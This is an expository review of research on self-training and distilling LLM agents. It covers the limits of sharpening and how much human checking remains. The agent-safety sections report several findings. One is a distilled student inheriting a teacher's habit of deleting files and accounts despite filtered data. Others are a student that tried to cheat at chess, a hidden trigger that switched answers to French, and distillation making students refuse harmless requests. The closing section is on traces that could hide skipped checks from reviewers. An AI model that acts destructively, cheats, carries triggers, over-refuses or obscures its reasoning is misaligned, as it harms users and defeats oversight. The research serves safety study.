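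An untrained control measures all this noise if it goes through the same tests as the trained models, the same number of times. On a larger problem set, Xu and colleagues counted five false losses with two tests of the untrained model, but typically eight with four tests, the number the trained models had. For the competition problems, their better method pools all 11 tests of the untrained model (1,408 attempts per problem) and checks whether the trained model's success rate is significantly higher. This method found no false gains when they held out each test in turn and treated it as a trained model.

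### What Phantom Gains found after training

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 new problems each, updating only a small set of added weights. In one version, the model learned from its own solutions that reached the correct answer, as in STaR. In another, it learned from solutions that agreed with the majority of its eight attempts. A third version used the same majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also distilled a much stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, into Qwen3-8B, using only solutions with correct answers.

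The most informative problems were the 22 that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training | Change in average accuracy, by run (points) | Rarely solved problems improved, by run (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, checked against answers (STaR) | +1.8 | 2 |
| Own solutions, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, majority vote | +1.6 | 1 |
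| Distillation from the stronger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None (11 repeat tests) | – | 0 each time |

Distillation solved problems that self-training mostly did not. A statistical test also rejected the explanation that distillation had only multiplied the odds of success on every problem by a larger common factor than self-training had. If anything, the table understates the gap, because the distilled models copied the teacher's long-winded style and 36% to 46% of their answers hit the length limit. Cut-off answers also affect the results for the reinforcement-learning version, which fell into endless repetition in all three runs. By the checkpoint in the table, 76% of its answers were cut off.

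The result is much less clear for the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. Distillation improved performance on five of them in at least one run and self-training on two, a difference that could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to rarely solved problems. They also state that no self-training version got more than one correct answer in 128 on any of the ten. This conflicts with the two improvements they report for self-training, because their test could not have detected an improvement from a single correct answer.

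To measure losses, Xu and colleagues built a separate set of 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time. They counted a problem as lost if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts before training, but its success rate then fell below 41% and had not risen back above 59% by the last round. In one run each, STaR lost 106 problems and majority-vote fine-tuning lost 88, while the control lost eight. Distillation lost 177, but they excluded that figure because so many of its answers were cut off.

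STaR gained 149 problems and lost 106, but most of this change was hidden in its average accuracy, which rose by 5.6 points. The model may still solve a lost problem in a third of its attempts. But over half the losses were larger than any change in the untrained model's success rate between tests. Xu and colleagues chose problems that the model solved about half the time because success rates on those change most easily, so a more typical test would show a smaller share of losses.

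Majority-voting results were also unpredictable. In a comparison on 175 of these problems, one run gained more than it lost and two others did the reverse, although all three used the same method and training problems.

The study covers one small model trained for about 270 steps on single-answer mathematics problems. The training problems were much easier than the competition problems, and a model trained on problems it can already solve has little chance to learn harder ones. The results are therefore good evidence that a short loop of this kind mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but they do not refute the claims about prolonged training.

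### Whether tools change the answer

The data-processing inequality does not rule out new information for an agent with a search engine, because each search adds text that the model did not write. Fine-tuning on summaries of that text could store some of the facts in the weights. A second search can also depend on what the first one found, as in the bird example, and repeating the first search many times won't help if no page contains both facts. Yue and colleagues named this kind of repeated interaction as one way reinforcement learning might get past the base model's limits.

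But the untrained agent has the same search engine. If it sometimes makes the right two searches, training it to make them more often is still sharpening, even though the retrieved facts are new to the model.

*KARL* (2026) claims to go beyond sharpening with a knowledge agent built on the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three iterations of reinforcement learning, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. Sharpening alone could produce this large improvement. If the chance of solving a problem rose from 10% to 60%, two attempts after training would succeed 84% of the time, compared with 81% for 16 attempts before. Many of the base models tested by Yue and colleagues also needed more than 16 attempts to catch up with their trained versions. The trained agent solved some questions that the base model had failed, which the paper calls direct evidence of new capabilities.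 Testing the base model again on those questions would show how many it might have solved by chance.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 HotpotQA questions, either with GRPO or by imitating expert trajectories. They then tested the trained and untrained agents on 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, allowing 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. The untrained agent solved 77 questions, the GRPO agent 81 and the imitation-trained agent 73.

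GRPO lowered the agent's accuracy with one attempt from 36.3% to 33.5% but raised it with many attempts, the reverse of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. But the gain at 64 attempts comes from five questions that only the GRPO agent solved and one that only the untrained agent solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, the GRPO agent also gained three and lost three, which gives some idea of the noise. Zhai and colleagues call the gain a true expansion of what the agent can do, yet they attribute it to a shift in probability towards strategies the base model already had.

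The evidence for a difference between GRPO and imitation is stronger. Nine questions were solvable only by the GRPO agent, and one only by the imitation-trained agent. Across 64 attempts at a question, the untrained agent tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches, the GRPO agent 46 and the imitation-trained agent 15. The imitation-trained agent copied expert trajectories, so an agent that copies its own might lose a different amount of variety. Zhai and colleagues rewarded the GRPO agent for matching known answers, so its results may not carry over to an agent that judges itself.

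## What does a smaller model inherit when the agent is distilled into it?

Distillation from a stronger model helped with problems that self-training mostly left unsolved, so a student can gain more from a good teacher than from its own attempts. In the simplest version, developers fine-tune the student on the teacher's recorded thoughts, queries and answers. The loss measures only whether the student writes the same words in the same context. The student can therefore learn the teacher's format and habits without the knowledge behind them, and it can pick up faults that nobody would find by reading the training data.

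### Style is easier to copy than knowledge

In 2023, several groups trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT by training them on its outputs, and reported that these imitators were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, trained mostly on conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and academic subjects, the imitators did no better than before the imitation training, and sometimes worse.

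In one example, the imitator had to explain how a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms improves on an older method. It copied ChatGPT's layout, with an opening paragraph and a list of differences, but its explanation was completely wrong. Raters without expertise could easily miss the error. More imitation data did not close the gap with ChatGPT, but starting from a larger base model helped a lot.

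Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 trivia questions and answers written by ChatGPT, the imitator's accuracy on similar questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Distilling a search agent is also a narrow task, and the search engine supplies most of the facts. This may be why the smallest PaLM 2 agent came so close to the large one. The student still needs some knowledge of its own, for example to notice that a ranking of birds by level flight doesn't answer the question.

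### The student has to act on its own history

A student trained only on the teacher's trajectories, like a model trained on stale data, gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. If it makes an error on 2% of steps, $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ of its ten-step attempts contain at least one error.

If errors had no effect on later steps, the average attempt would contain 0.2 errors. Suppose instead that the first error leads to pages unlike any in the training data, where the student gets 30% of the remaining steps wrong. The average rises to 0.44 errors, although the student is as accurate as before on pages like those it was trained on.

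On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student act during training. It uses the same kind of loss as self-distillation, but the teacher is a separate model. The idea resembles DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) describes DAgger as a method in which an expert says what to do in the situations the learner has reached. In the bird example, if the student retrieved the wrong ranking, the teacher's predictions could favour a second search.

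This takes more computation than copying finished trajectories. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the teacher is usually a larger model that supplies a signal for every token. The teacher therefore has to process every new attempt, and the student has to keep running new searches. Developers also need access to the teacher's token probabilities, and comparing these with the student's is much simpler if both models divide text into the same tokens.

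The student seems to learn a way of reasoning more than particular solutions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found little difference between training on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that it never solved, and 25,000 chosen at random. Training on school mathematics alone, or on very hard problems alone, still produced more than 80% of the gain.

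For agents, the teacher's failures can matter more. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) describes students that learned to complete tasks their teacher never completed, then lost much of that ability as training went on. Success on those tasks fell from its peak by 27.4 percentage points for a Qwen student and 22.1 for a Gemma student, but success on tasks the teacher always completed stayed near its peak. Stopping training early could not have saved every gain, because the Gemma student's success on one type of household task fell from 74.2% to 28.0% while its success on two other types was still at its highest.

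### A teacher can follow the student into a mistake

The teacher's advice also gets worse when the student's history is bad enough. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that the share of attempts in which a student repeated itself rose from 16.8% to 48% during on-policy distillation. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. When the teacher continued the text from the start of such a loop, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

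*AuXSpec* (2026), on models that write formal specifications for programs, measures how this affects the training signal. The student's next token matched the teacher's top choice 90.7% of the time before a loop began and 98.9% of the time inside it. The loss per token fell by 86% inside the loop, which left little training signal to correct the output where it was worst.

One possible remedy is for the teacher to write a repair where the attempt went wrong and for the student to continue from there. In a pilot experiment, *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* found that a student trained this way did 3.1 points worse than one that had rewritten its own failures, though the interval ran from 6.6 points worse to 0.4 better. In the main study, the teacher's text made no difference. Xia and colleagues did get gains from having the teacher take over, but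 they kept only continuations that completed the task.

### Deleting a bad step leaves it in later examples

Flawed histories also cause problems when developers train on recorded trajectories. Aksitov and colleagues noted that in their hand-filtered pilot, a deleted step still appeared in the context of later steps.

Suppose that 2% of steps are flawed, independently of one another, in a set of ten-step trajectories. Deleting them removes 2% of the examples. But the share of the remaining examples with a flawed step somewhere in their history is

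$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(1 - 0.98^{\,t-1}\right) \approx 8.5\%$$

The share was probably much higher in the pilot, where the researchers deleted about a third of the steps and trajectories averaged nine steps. If the faults were evenly spread and each step's context included all earlier steps, about two thirds of the surviving examples would have had a deleted step in their history.

The effect depends on what the agent did next. If it noticed that it had the wrong ranking and searched again, the example teaches recovery and is worth keeping. Zeng and colleagues left mistakes in the record for a similar purpose. If the agent went on to look up the speed of the wrong bird, the example teaches the student to accept a bad ranking, even if the original query is deleted.

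Developers could discard everything from the first flawed step onwards. In the ten-step case, this would remove about 10% of the examples, including any good recoveries. No published experiment seems to have isolated how much these leftover errors harm a distilled agent.

### Traits can pass through unrelated data

All these faults are visible in the text, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a kind of inheritance that isn't, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on this output often acquired the trait.

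Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated this design with open models. They told the teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any response with anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the rest. When the animal was a wolf, a Qwen student with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about animals, compared with 8.9% before training. When the prompt called the student ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

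A simplified calculation shows how this could happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number task with respect to its weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

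$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

So a small step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. The student may still not acquire the trait, because the step may miss the part of $\Delta$ that produces it. The argument holds only if the two models start from the same weights.

The experiments mostly agree with this. Cloud and colleagues found that the love of owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Draganov and colleagues found an exception, in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered many subjects. A self-training loop always meets the condition of a shared base, because each version of the agent descends from the same model.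 A smaller student has usually been pretrained separately, which should weaken the effect.

### How reliable the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. They trained their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was weak when they added very few or very many weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its default system prompt did so in 19.9% when the test prompt called it ChatGPT instead of Qwen, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

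Other attempts have had mixed results. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in one of four models, and no transfer of a more complex message such as "AI is superior to humans". *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight new kinds of training task, though when the task was summarisation, a love of whales was passed on almost every time and a love of giraffes never was.

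A student can also inherit more complicated traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a control trained on the original model's answers did not improve. In another test, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at chess and had it generate number sequences. The student trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

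In the hardest test by Dubiński and colleagues, the student had to predict the outputs of a randomly generated neural network. It learned part of this skill only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens. When it trained on the teacher's sampled text, it learned only the answer format. On-policy distillation also trains on probabilities, so it may transmit more than training on sampled text does, but they did not test it.

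### An agent that learned to delete things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the effect in agents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

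The researchers then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder action. In another version, the student could investigate over several turns and its actions took effect. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random tasks. Another learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks as the deleting teacher, but with each deletion replaced by a reversible action.

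| Agent | Destructive action first, single turn (%) | Destructive action first, several turns (%) | Episodes ending in destruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

Part of the single-turn effect came from fine-tuning on short plans rather than from deletion. This training taught even the control students to act immediately, and some of those actions were destructive. That part of the effect almost vanished once the agents could investigate first, but the deleting teacher's student still chose a destructive action first about 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action control.

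The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the single-turn test, the three training runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The closest case to distilling an agent into a smaller model used a 3-billion-parameter student, whose destructive first actions over several turns rose from 12.4% to 31.3%. However, the experiment had no control model of that size. For a student from a different family, Qwen, the single-turn average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one run in three fell well below the starting level.

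The signal behind these results may also be less hidden than in the number experiments. Plans about files and accounts are much more closely related to deletion than number lists are to owls, and Dang and colleagues could partly tell the teachers' plans apart by wording and choice of tools. They did not find which feature passed the habit to the student. The deleting teacher's plans favoured milder actions than the control teacher's, so copying the visible choices alone should have made the student more cautious.

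### What filtering by content can and can't do

Dang and colleagues also had a language model look for any hint of destruction in the plans that had passed the word filter. It removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate of destructive first actions did not fall. A content filter is still useful for removing explicit bad steps, but these results show that a student trained on filtered data can still act destructively.

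The filter itself might transmit information through what it removes. It removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, and in one run it left no examples for 38 of the 60 task prompts. A reviewer who checked each remaining plan would not notice what was missing. The missing plans can't be the whole explanation, since the effect persisted in larger models whose filtered data were mostly intact.

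Dang and colleagues recommend testing how the teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations instead of relying on inspecting the data. For a search agent, the tests could include questions with conflicting sources or no good answer. Developers would also need a control student, or they might mistake the effects of a new format for an inherited preference.

### A teacher that knows too much

A teacher can mislead its student even when all its predictions are right, if they depend on privileged information. Suppose that two questions look identical to the student at some point, but the teacher knows that one needs a ranking by level flight and the other a ranking by top speed. The teacher chooses correctly every time. The student can't tell the cases apart, so the best it can do is learn the average of the teacher's predictions:

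$$\bar q(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\,q(a \mid h, c)\;\middle|\;h\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the history available to both models, $c$ is the teacher's extra information, and $a$ is the next token. The student guesses between the two rankings. It also never learns to check which one fits the question, because the teacher didn't need to check. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Harne et al., 2026) attributes failures of self-distillation in mathematics to this averaging.

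*PAST* (2026) proves that a perfect teacher of this kind can teach its student nothing. The task is to write $T$ identical binary digits. The student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% when $T$ is 10. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's attempt and predicts that digit at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote the string itself. But the student doesn't have that digit while writing, and the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The teacher's predictions therefore average to the same even odds the student already uses, and the student doesn't change.

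Students may also learn to refer to information they don't have. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students who saw only a competition problem wrote phrases such as "the given solution", although they had not been given one. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* found that this kind of training reduced accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms across five models that reason at length before answering. The loss grew with the amount of privileged information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews such results and attributes the harm to the kind of information used rather than to self-distillation itself. It notes that the same information helped models trained to answer without long reasoning.

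It is also unclear what the models learned in the successful cases. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced the programming gains of SDPO, whose teacher sees error messages and successful attempts. The improved programs passed new test cases for the training problems, but the model did no better on new problems. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) replaced the teacher's reference solutions with solutions to unrelated problems, and concluded that most of the benefit came from a worked example's general effect on the teacher's behaviour, not from knowing the answer.

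Agents may benefit more from a better-informed teacher than a model solving a mathematics problem alone does, because they can look up some of what the teacher already knew. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of distillation worked for agents over several turns and could beat the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

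### Refusals, prohibitions and confidence

Few studies have measured whether safety training survives distillation, and their results differ. Distillation can make a student refuse far too often. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes a form of on-policy distillation that compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for whole responses. This objective favours the opening of a response if both models assign similar probabilities to the text that follows, as they presumably tend to for refusals. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student ended up refusing nearly all harmless requests, and a Gemma student with a larger teacher also became prone to refusing them. Letting the Qwen student reason before answering only delayed this. Objectives that compare the models one token at a time avoid the bias.

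In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. When the task forbade destruction, for instance because an account was under a legal hold, they acted destructively in 0% to 3% of trials in all but one condition, where the rate was 14.1%. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics were also close to the original model's. A safety test that used only clear prohibitions would therefore have missed most of the change in how the students handled ambiguous tasks.

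Experiments on whether students inherit hidden triggers gave conflicting results. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only after a certain phrase, and its students inherited none of this behavior, perhaps because the teacher had learned the rule poorly. Dubiński and colleagues used a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names.

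The evidence on confidence comes from self-distillation. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, among the reported effects of teachers that see reference solutions. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites work by Kaur and colleagues finding that such training also suppressed checking and self-correction. A search agent with these faults would stop searching too early and be less likely to catch the error in its final checks.

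## How much human work does the loop remove, and what must people still check?

Much of the appeal of self-training is that it needs fewer people, but somebody still has to notice when an agent becomes overconfident or too ready to delete things. Aksitov and colleagues trained their search agent without human labels, meaning that nobody marked the steps in the two main training batches as good or bad. People did supply much of what the training loop used, and one mistake there could affect far more training examples than one wrong label would.

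### What people supplied to the search agent

| Human input | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the agent's five prompts | 31 (nine for deciding what to search for, six for summarising, five for drafting, six for checking relevance, five for checking support) | Collecting the first batch |
| Questions from HotpotQA and three Reddit sets | 2,000 | Both batches |
| Written instructions for the ranker | One prompt, without worked examples | Choosing training examples |
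| Review of the pilot data | 4,518 examples | A baseline for comparison |
| Worked examples for the automatic grader | Five | Testing |
| Test questions with reference answers | 225 | Choosing settings (Bamboogle only) and final tests |
| Human grades | 900 answers in the final tests, plus answers from earlier agents | Final tests and validating the automatic grader |

Aksitov and colleagues acknowledge that the worked examples are demonstrations. In one, the question is whether an Ikea loveseat will fit in a Honda Odyssey without folding down a seat. The agent has already found the loveseat's dimensions, and the person who wrote the example supplied the next thought, that the car's cargo size is still missing, and a query to find it. Bamboogle tests the same skill of combining facts from two searches. The first batch of 17,970 training examples grew out of 31 demonstrations, or about 580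 per demonstration.

The ranker also depended on human work done before the project began. It was an instruction-tuned model, meaning its developers had already trained it to follow requests. Such training usually relies on examples or ratings from people, and it is probably why the model could rank steps without any worked examples in its prompt.

Human answers also influenced training indirectly. Bamboogle's answer key never entered the training data, but the researchers used it to help choose which trained model to keep.

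### Where the work went in other systems

The demonstrations and comparisons that Nakano and colleagues collected for WebGPT took about 5,100 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. They hired 56 contractors, but the five busiest supplied about half the data. The contractors sometimes annotated individual claims and rated answers on several criteria, but training used only their final judgement of better, worse or equal.

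A year later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described training a chatbot to avoid harmful responses without human labels of harm. A model criticised and rewrote its own responses according to written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. A model then used written principles to compare pairs of responses, and its choices helped train a preference model for reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote 16 principles for each stage, and the model made 182,831 comparisons.

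People did most of the remaining work. They supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,496 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and crowdworkers made another 18,409 comparisons to test the results. The researchers also had to read the chatbot's responses. After too much training, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to hostile prompts, and it could be overly harsh, so they rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction.

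In ReST-EM, most of the human work goes into the training problems and their answers or test cases. Singh and colleagues note that any new task would need its own problems and a way to score solutions. A fairly small set of problems may be enough, though, since a single round on 1,000 MATH questions brought a substantial gain.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model also writes its own training problems. Each problem gives two of three items (a program, its input and its output), and the model must supply the third. Ordinary Python software runs the programs to check the results. If the model solves a problem in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is $1 - \bar r$, or zero if the model always or never succeeds. This favours problems that the model solves only occasionally.

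The process started with a single program that returned its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score across programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people scored 48.6.

People wrote none of these training problems or answers, but they designed the three types of problem, the prompts, the reward and the checks on whether a problem was valid. One check runs each program twice to test whether it always gives the same output. A program that gives a different output one time in ten would pass this check 82% of the time, so people still need to examine the rules of even an automatic verifier.

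*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) describes the system most similar to the search agent. It starts with two copies of an instruction-tuned model. One copy, the proposer, writes questions and answers using Wikipedia and a search engine, and the other, the solver, tries to answer the questions. The 3-billion-parameter solver averaged 32.6% on seven question sets, almost matching the 32.7% scored by Search-R1, an agent trained on human questions and answers. It did much worse than Search-R1 on Bamboogle, scoring 20.0% against 31.5%.

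Replacing human-written questions with generated ones takes more computation. With standard GRPO, Yue and colleagues would have needed 20 runs for each starting point, four for the proposer to write questions and 16 for the solver to attempt each question four times. They reduced this to six by having the proposer write one question and the solver attempt it five times, then comparing the question's reward with those of other questions that need the same number of steps.

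| System | Source of training tasks | Judge during training | Main human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | Mostly Reddit users | Reward model trained on human comparisons | 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | People and models | Preference model trained on human and AI comparisons | 16 principles per stage, 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,496 hostile prompts |
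| ReST-EM (2023) | Existing problem sets | Answer key or test cases | 9,842 problems with answers or tests |
| Search agent (2023) | Existing question sets | Prompted language model | 31 worked examples and 2,000 questions |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | The model itself | Python | Problem types, prompts and validity checks |
| Dr. Zero (2026) | The model itself, using Wikipedia | Match with the proposer's answer | Prompts, reward and mixture of question types |

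Most of the labour of marking outputs disappeared. Thirty-one worked examples and 2,000 borrowed questions took far less work than 5,100 hours. But better pretrained models would have saved some of this labour even without self-training. Nakano and colleagues needed demonstrations partly because GPT-3 could not yet use the commands for their browser, whereas PaLM 2-L could follow the search agent's format from a few examples in a prompt.

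Each remaining piece of human work affects more of the training data. In WebGPT, a wrong human judgment affected one of about 16,000 training comparisons. In Constitutional AI, the software picked one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, so a badly worded principle would have affected about 11,400 comparisons.

All these systems also depended on people for their final tests. In Dr. Zero, a third round of training lowered the 7-billion-parameter solver's average score from 37.2% to 36.0%, and the main results use the model from the second round. Without human-made benchmarks, the researchers could easily have kept the worse model.

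### Reading the data before the model learns from it

Contractors had to read WebGPT's answers to label them, and people who read thousands of answers can notice problems that a rating form doesn't cover. If a loop uses no human labels, nobody has to read the answers. Bai and colleagues warn that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

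Growing-batch methods let developers restore some of this reading. Each batch is complete before the model trains on it, so developers can search it, compare it with the previous batch and delete what they don't want. In online training, the model learns from its outputs almost as soon as it writes them, so by the time developers find a problem in the logs, the model has usually trained on it.

Few teams could read everything. Aksitov and colleagues reviewed all 4,518 examples in their pilot, but their second round had 72,424, 16 times as many. A random sample takes much less work. If a share $p$ of the examples has a fault, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is

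$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a fault in 1% of the examples and a sample of 300, this is $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$.

| Share of examples with the fault | Faulty examples in a batch of 72,424 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,621 | About 60 |
| 1% | 724 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 72 | About 3,000 |

If reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 examples, they have good evidence that the fault affects less than about 1% of the batch. In a batch of 70,000, that could still mean almost 700 faulty examples.

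### What a random sample misses

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a fault when they see it. If they overlook half the faulty examples, they need a sample of about 600 instead of 300. A search agent's faults are easy to overlook. The query "fastest birds" looks sensible, but a reviewer would have to read the results carefully to learn that the ranking was for level flight. WebGPT's contractors took about ten minutes to compare two answers with their references. At that pace, 300 examples would take 50 hours.

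A fault may also occur mostly in one rare kind of question. Suppose that 2% of the examples concern medicine and that the agent invents a source in a quarter of those and in no others. The overall rate is 0.5%, so a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including no invented sources. A separate sample of 50 medical examples would include about 12 with invented sources. Developers should therefore sample the riskiest subjects separately, but this helps only if they can guess which subjects those are.

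Reviewers should sample steps from many trajectories. Steps from the same trajectory share a history, so 300 steps from 300 trajectories are more informative than 300 steps from 33. Reviewers should also sample what the filter discarded, because if the judge wrongly rejects good answers to one kind of question, the examples that remain won't show the error.

Sometimes no single example may show the problem. In the deletion experiments of Dang and colleagues, only tests of the trained model could have revealed it.

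Repeating the audit every round helps catch faults that spread. Suppose a fault begins in 0.2% of examples and the judge's preference for it triples its odds each round. A sample of 300 examples has a 45% chance of including the fault in the first batch, 83% in the second and over 99% in the third. Reviewers would probably catch it, but perhaps only after the model had trained on it once or twice. Developers can undo the damage if they have kept the earlier models and batches.

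### When one model family writes, judges and tests

In the search agent's loop, versions of PaLM 2-L wrote the trajectories, ranked the steps and graded most of the test answers. Models tend to overrate their own work, and even impartial versions of one model are likely to share misconceptions because they learned largely from the same text.

Suppose the ranker and the grader each miss 20% of a certain kind of error. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% get past both, and the grader's approval looks like confirmation that the ranker was right.

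The search agent's grader was given a reference answer, which helped it catch some factual errors. If PaLM 2-L had the wrong speed for the golden eagle, comparing the agent's answer with the reference, "320 km/h", would expose the error. But the grader was prompted to check only whether the agent's answer implied the reference answer, so an answer with the right speed could pass even if it added a false claim about the eagle's habitat or cited the wrong snippets.

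Dr. Zero has less protection during training, because the proposer's own answer serves as the reference. When $k$ of the solver's $n$ attempts match that answer, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \frac{n-k}{n-1} \quad \text{for } 0 < k < n$$

and zero when none or all of them match, leaving out a bonus for correct formatting. With five attempts, a single match earns the full reward of 1, while four matches earn 0.25.

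If the proposer's answer is wrong and the solver never gives it, the question earns nothing. But if the solver makes the same mistake in 20% of its attempts, the question has a 67% chance of earning a reward and a 41% chance of earning the maximum. When the solver trains on the question, it also earns a reward each time it repeats the mistake. The rule therefore tends to remove only the mistakes that the two models don't share. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that this rule, together with instructions to base answers on retrieved passages, reduces incorrect answers but doesn't eliminate them.

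Human evaluation helps because people's mistakes are less likely to match the model's, but how much it helps depends on what evaluators can see and are told to do. The contractors who supplied WebGPT's training comparisons judged whether references supported the claims in an answer, and did not have to research the facts themselves. An answer based on a reliable page about the wrong kind of speed could therefore satisfy them.

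Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors, who had not seen the detailed instructions, to compare WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They removed the references and told the contractors to use a search engine to check any claims that weren't obvious. The contractors preferred the best model's answers 69% of the time. Their judgement is better evidence than another round of ratings from the original group, because it did not depend on the sources the model had chosen.

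Human evaluators can share mistakes too, especially if they follow the same instructions. In earlier work by Anthropic, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting chatbot often refused to discuss controversial questions. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues told evaluators to prefer a response that explained its objections if both were equally harmless. An independent evaluation therefore needs new instructions as well as new evaluators. It should also include the untrained model as a control, for the same reason that automatic tests should.

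### Rewarding what the model writes about its reasoning

Reviewers often use a reasoning trace to understand why an agent acted as it did. In the search agent's loop, though, the ranker judged candidate steps that included the agent's thoughts, and the thoughts in the winning candidate became training text.

This could make the traces less informative. Suppose two candidates contain the same query, but one includes a note that the agent has not checked what kind of speed a ranking uses, while the other describes the ranking as clear. A ranker told to favour well-supported steps may choose the more confident version. After several rounds, the agent might skip the check just as often but rarely mention it. Its reasoning would then seem to have improved to someone reading the traces. Aksitov and colleagues did not test for this.

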